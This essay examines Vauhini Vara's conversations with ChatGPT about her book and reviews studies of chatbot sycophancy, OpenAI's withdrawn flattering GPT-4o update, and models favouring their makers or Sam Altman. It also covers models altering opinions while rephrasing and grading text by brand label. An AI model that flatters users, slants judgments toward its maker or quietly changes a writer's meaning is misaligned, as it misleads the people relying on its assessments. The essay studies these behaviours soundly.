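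Vara had faced this problem before, with "Ghosts." When it first appeared, the essay ended with GPT-3's words, and some readers thought the program had communicated something real about grief. She rewrote the ending for *Searches* so that the essay closes in her own words, and she told Hassanwalia that she did so to make clear that the product fell short. She also ended the book itself with people's words. But neither ending can help people who know the dialogues only from a headline or a quoted exchange, and they are probably the most likely to believe that she wanted ChatGPT's advice.

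## What experiments and company disclosures add

Vara's dialogues show that ChatGPT sometimes praises a writer before criticising her and sometimes drafts glowing paragraphs about Sam Altman unasked, but they can't establish how often. If ChatGPT produced the Altman paragraphs in only one conversation in twenty, a writer could still get them on her first try, and her transcript would look just like one from a program that produced them every time. Vara's repeat attempts make so low a rate less likely, but she gave no count, so nobody can estimate the rate from them.

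The dialogues show even less about causes. ChatGPT could have written the same page about Altman because of a bias toward OpenAI, admiring articles in its training data, a tendency to write warmly about any well-known person, or the earlier discussion of balance.

### A test that could separate the causes

To tell them apart, a researcher could rerun the conversation many times, changing one thing at a time. Vara's messages depended partly on ChatGPT's replies, so the researcher would first have to turn her side into a fixed script. They would run the script with ChatGPT in, say, a hundred fresh sessions, then in another hundred with the pages about Altman replaced by equally critical ones about Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic. They would also run both versions with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Readers who didn't know which chatbot had written what would score each portrait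 for warmth, count the invented details and record whether the chatbot had written a draft without being asked.

Suppose ChatGPT's portraits of Altman average 8 out of 10 for warmth and its portraits of Amodei average 6. The gap could reflect favouritism, or Altman may just have had better press. If Claude's portraits also average 8 and 6, the gap probably has nothing to do with who made the chatbot. If Claude's average 7 for both men, ChatGPT leans two points further toward Altman than Claude does, and his reputation can't easily explain the difference. But that difference might come from a slant toward Amodei in Claude's portraits. Testing a third chatbot, from a company that neither man runs, would help show which chatbot is slanted.

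Swapping only the names wouldn't work. The models have learned from so much text in which Altman runs OpenAI that a chapter putting Amodei there would look like a mistake. The researcher would need real reporting on both men. It would also be worth leaving out "I'm nervous" in some sessions and moving the Altman pages to the start, before any talk of balance, in others.

None of the experiments below gives a chatbot a critical book in this way, so none tests Vara's case directly, but several test something similar to parts of it.

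### Flattery

If raters prefer warmer answers, training on their ratings can make a chatbot more flattering without anyone asking for it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this effect in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to label the answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred. No single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

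The same researchers ran an experiment similar to what Vara did. They asked five AI assistants, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to math problems. They first asked without giving any opinion of the text, then added a sentence saying that the user really liked it, really disliked it, had written it or had not written it. GPT-4 judged whether the new comments were more positive than the original ones.

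The assistants frequently gave the same text warmer comments when users said they liked it or had written it, and cooler ones when users said they disliked it. Vara presented her chapters as her own work, which alone would probably have made ChatGPT's comments warmer.

This method measures only how far the comments shift, so a model that gave every poem the same undeserved praise would pass. According to *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), which reuses the method, a maximally sycophantic model would always be warmer about poems the user likes and never about poems the user dislikes. The paper also describes training on human ratings as making sycophancy worse. But when Sharma and colleagues pushed a model's answers harder toward whatever the rating predictor preferred, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

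They also tested what happens when a user tentatively suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. Accuracy fell by as much as 27%, with Meta's Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. This is relevant to the exchange in which Vara told ChatGPT that she guessed it would still find her too negative, although there was no correct answer for it to abandon.

More recent models did fairly well on a different measure. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts, written with help from language models, to test 14 models for six kinds of manipulative behaviour. Sycophancy appeared in 13% of conversations on average and in 16% with GPT-4o, a model Vara may have used. But the sycophancy prompts were written as if by users who believed in conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, such as a flat Earth, and a chatbot that corrects such beliefs can still overpraise a user's writing.

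Their category for false friendship is closer to ChatGPT's claim that it was looking forward to Vara's next chapters. GPT-4o showed this behaviour in 84% of conversations, but the prompts invited it. In a typical prompt, the user describes a terrible day and says he could really use a friend.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

The best evidence that ratings can make ChatGPT itself more flattering comes from OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

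According to the post, OpenAI scores a model's answers during training on several things, including whether they are correct, safe and to users' liking. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main score that had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

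OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of its required pre-release checks measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

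Pantheon published *Searches* on 8 April, before this update, so the update can't explain what ChatGPT told Vara. Still, OpenAI wrote that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", which suggests the concern was older than the update.

OpenAI already had a rule against this behaviour. The former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a whole section against sycophancy. OpenAI evidently didn't want this result, but it still released a version of ChatGPT that broke the rule. A written rule is therefore poor evidence of how a particular version behaves.

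The episode partly supports Vara's argument that commercial interest explains the chatbot's manner. OpenAI let users' approval outweigh its testers' doubts, so a more flattering product reached the public without anyone having to decide that flattery was good for business. But the company withdrew the update within days, which it presumably wouldn't have done if it simply wanted as much flattery as possible. It also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should discourage the crudest compliments but is also what a company would do to keep its customers. Neither post mentions advertising, so they aren't evidence for or against her speculation about it.

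### Favouring the maker

Kran and colleagues also measured brand bias, mostly with questions about chatbot quality or requests to compare AI companies, such as a request for information about the best chatbot model available today. They counted an answer as biased if it made the chatbot's own company or product seem better in any way. GPT-4 gave biased answers in 64% of conversations and GPT-4o in 63%. The average for all 14 models was 29%, and the rate for the small model Mistral 7B was 1%.

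Those are high rates, but the prompts were meant to provoke bias. The researchers used three language models as judges, whose ratings of brand bias agreed only moderately with human ratings. Asking ChatGPT for the best chatbot is also different from asking it to comment on a writer's chapters.

Another of their categories, "sneaking", fits the Altman passages better in one respect. They asked models to rephrase or correct a strongly worded opinion, such as the claim that traditional news outlets are obsolete, and checked whether the meaning had changed. The meaning changed in 52% of GPT-4o's answers and 79% on average. Agreement with human raters was again moderate. If models so often alter an opinion when asked only to rephrase or correct it, some of the softening in ChatGPT's drafts may have had little to do with Altman.

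Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, come closest to the proposed test. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts, and registered their method in advance. Some of the prompts are close to Vara's questions, asking whether the author treats the company fairly, whether the story leaves out something important, or how it reflects on the chief executive. Language models then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how favourable they were. A statistical model estimated how much more favourable each company's models were toward their own maker, after adjusting for how bad each story was and how favourable each chatbot was in general.

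On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (the theoretical maximum), OpenAI's models scored 0.036, and GPT-4o alone scored 0.032. Models from Elon Musk's company xAI scored highest at 0.148, followed by DeepSeek's at 0.082 and Anthropic's at 0.047. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no evidence of favouritism, so chatbots don't inevitably develop it.

OpenAI's score is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to only about a seventh of a point on the judges' five-point scale. Finke and Casper caution that the scale makes the bias look smaller than it is, because no usable model could come near the maximum. They also say that people can't detect such favouritism in ordinary conversations, only through large statistical tests. Vara noticed apparent favouritism while reading her own conversation, so either she got an unusually strong example or the main cause was something other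 than bias towards OpenAI. The second seems more likely, given how much of the conversation had been about being more positive.

For *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues asked AI models questions that were identical except for the company named. In one, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst. Claude gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias toward OpenAI on this question or on another about the prospects of language models, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google.

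GPT models did less well at grading. The researchers gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a file of answers all written by one model but labelled with different models' names. On one of two sets of answers, it gave higher marks to those labelled GPT-4o than to those labelled Claude Opus 3. Claude's coding agent did the opposite. Grading short answers is quite different from commenting on a memoir, but in this experiment the program was at least judging text.

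### Altman's name

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave GPT-4o a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "hate", and asked it to put one of two names, Altman's or another, beside each. In its instructions, they told the model that it was ChatGPT in some runs and a competitor's model in others. The percentages are the share of answers that favoured Altman, so 50% would mean no preference.

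| What the researchers told GPT-4o | Altman against Sundar Pichai of Google | Altman against Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| That it was ChatGPT | 38% | 80% |
| That it was a competitor's model | 9% | 67% |

Each of Vara's explanations fits part of this table. GPT-4o favoured Altman over Amodei even when called by a competitor's name, and it favoured Pichai over Altman even when called ChatGPT, which suggests that the men's reputations matter a good deal. Lehr and colleagues think Amodei did worst because he is less well known. But calling the model ChatGPT raised Altman's share against both men. Their reputations can't explain that increase, because the researchers had changed only the model's supposed identity.

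A third explanation, which Vara didn't mention to Gross, is that a model may associate good things with whatever it is told it is. When the researchers told models that they were "Kingo", an invented chatbot, the models favoured the invented company that had supposedly trained it. No one had written anything admiring about that company or trained the models to promote it, but such an association would be enough to produce this result. If ChatGPT has the same tendency, even the instruction "You are ChatGPT" could make it describe Altman somewhat more favourably.

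Pairing names with words is an artificial task, and the effects were much smaller when the same researchers asked models for practical judgments. GPT-4o, under its own name, rated a job candidate who praised GPT and dismissed Gemini at 5.17 on a seven-point scale, and one who did the reverse at 4.98.

The line of instructions matters for other experiments too. GPT-4o strongly preferred its own name on ChatGPT's public website but showed no such preference through OpenAI's API for software developers, which didn't tell the model what it was. Finke and Casper also used an API, so their figure for GPT-4o could be too low for ChatGPT itself.

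None of this shows whether OpenAI intended any favouritism. Finke and Casper say their results can't distinguish a deliberate choice from an accidental effect of training or a goal the model developed without anyone intending it. They quote the Model Spec of September 2025, which forbids the assistant to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", including by emphasising some facts and omitting others. They suggest adding that a model should be impartial toward its own maker, and they ask the companies to report how they shape their models' views of their makers. Such a report would help answer Vara's question about Altman more than further transcripts would.

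### Influence on writers

Vara cites an experiment, led by researchers at Cornell, on whether a slanted assistant changes what people write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help. Another 508 had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested text in favour of social media, and 491 had one that suggested text against it. The suggestions appeared whenever a writer paused, and the writer could accept them word by word.

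Independent judges labelled the sentences. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Laziness doesn't fully explain this. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and the assistant still influenced those who spent four to six minutes on the task.

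Their opinions changed less than their writing. In a survey soon after the writing, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant had a similarly small effect in the other direction. The survey was too early to show whether the change lasted.

Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% called the assistant's suggestions unbalanced when they matched the participant's own view. Among participants whose views the suggestions opposed, 30% did, and more than half still called the assistant balanced and reasonable. This supports Vara's doubt that everyone would see what she saw in the Altman passages.

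The size of the effect doesn't apply to Vara's case. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately biased their assistants with hidden instructions to find out how much influence was possible. 86% of the full sentences the assistants suggested supported the assigned side, a far stronger slant than Finke and Casper found when OpenAI's models discussed news stories about OpenAI. The suggestions also interrupted people who were still working out what to say, on a task that took about six minutes. Vara had finished her chapters before she asked for comments, and she rejected every comment. The drafts about Altman are closest to the experiment because they offered her ready-made sentences with a point of view, but they replaced pages she had already written and could check against her own reporting.
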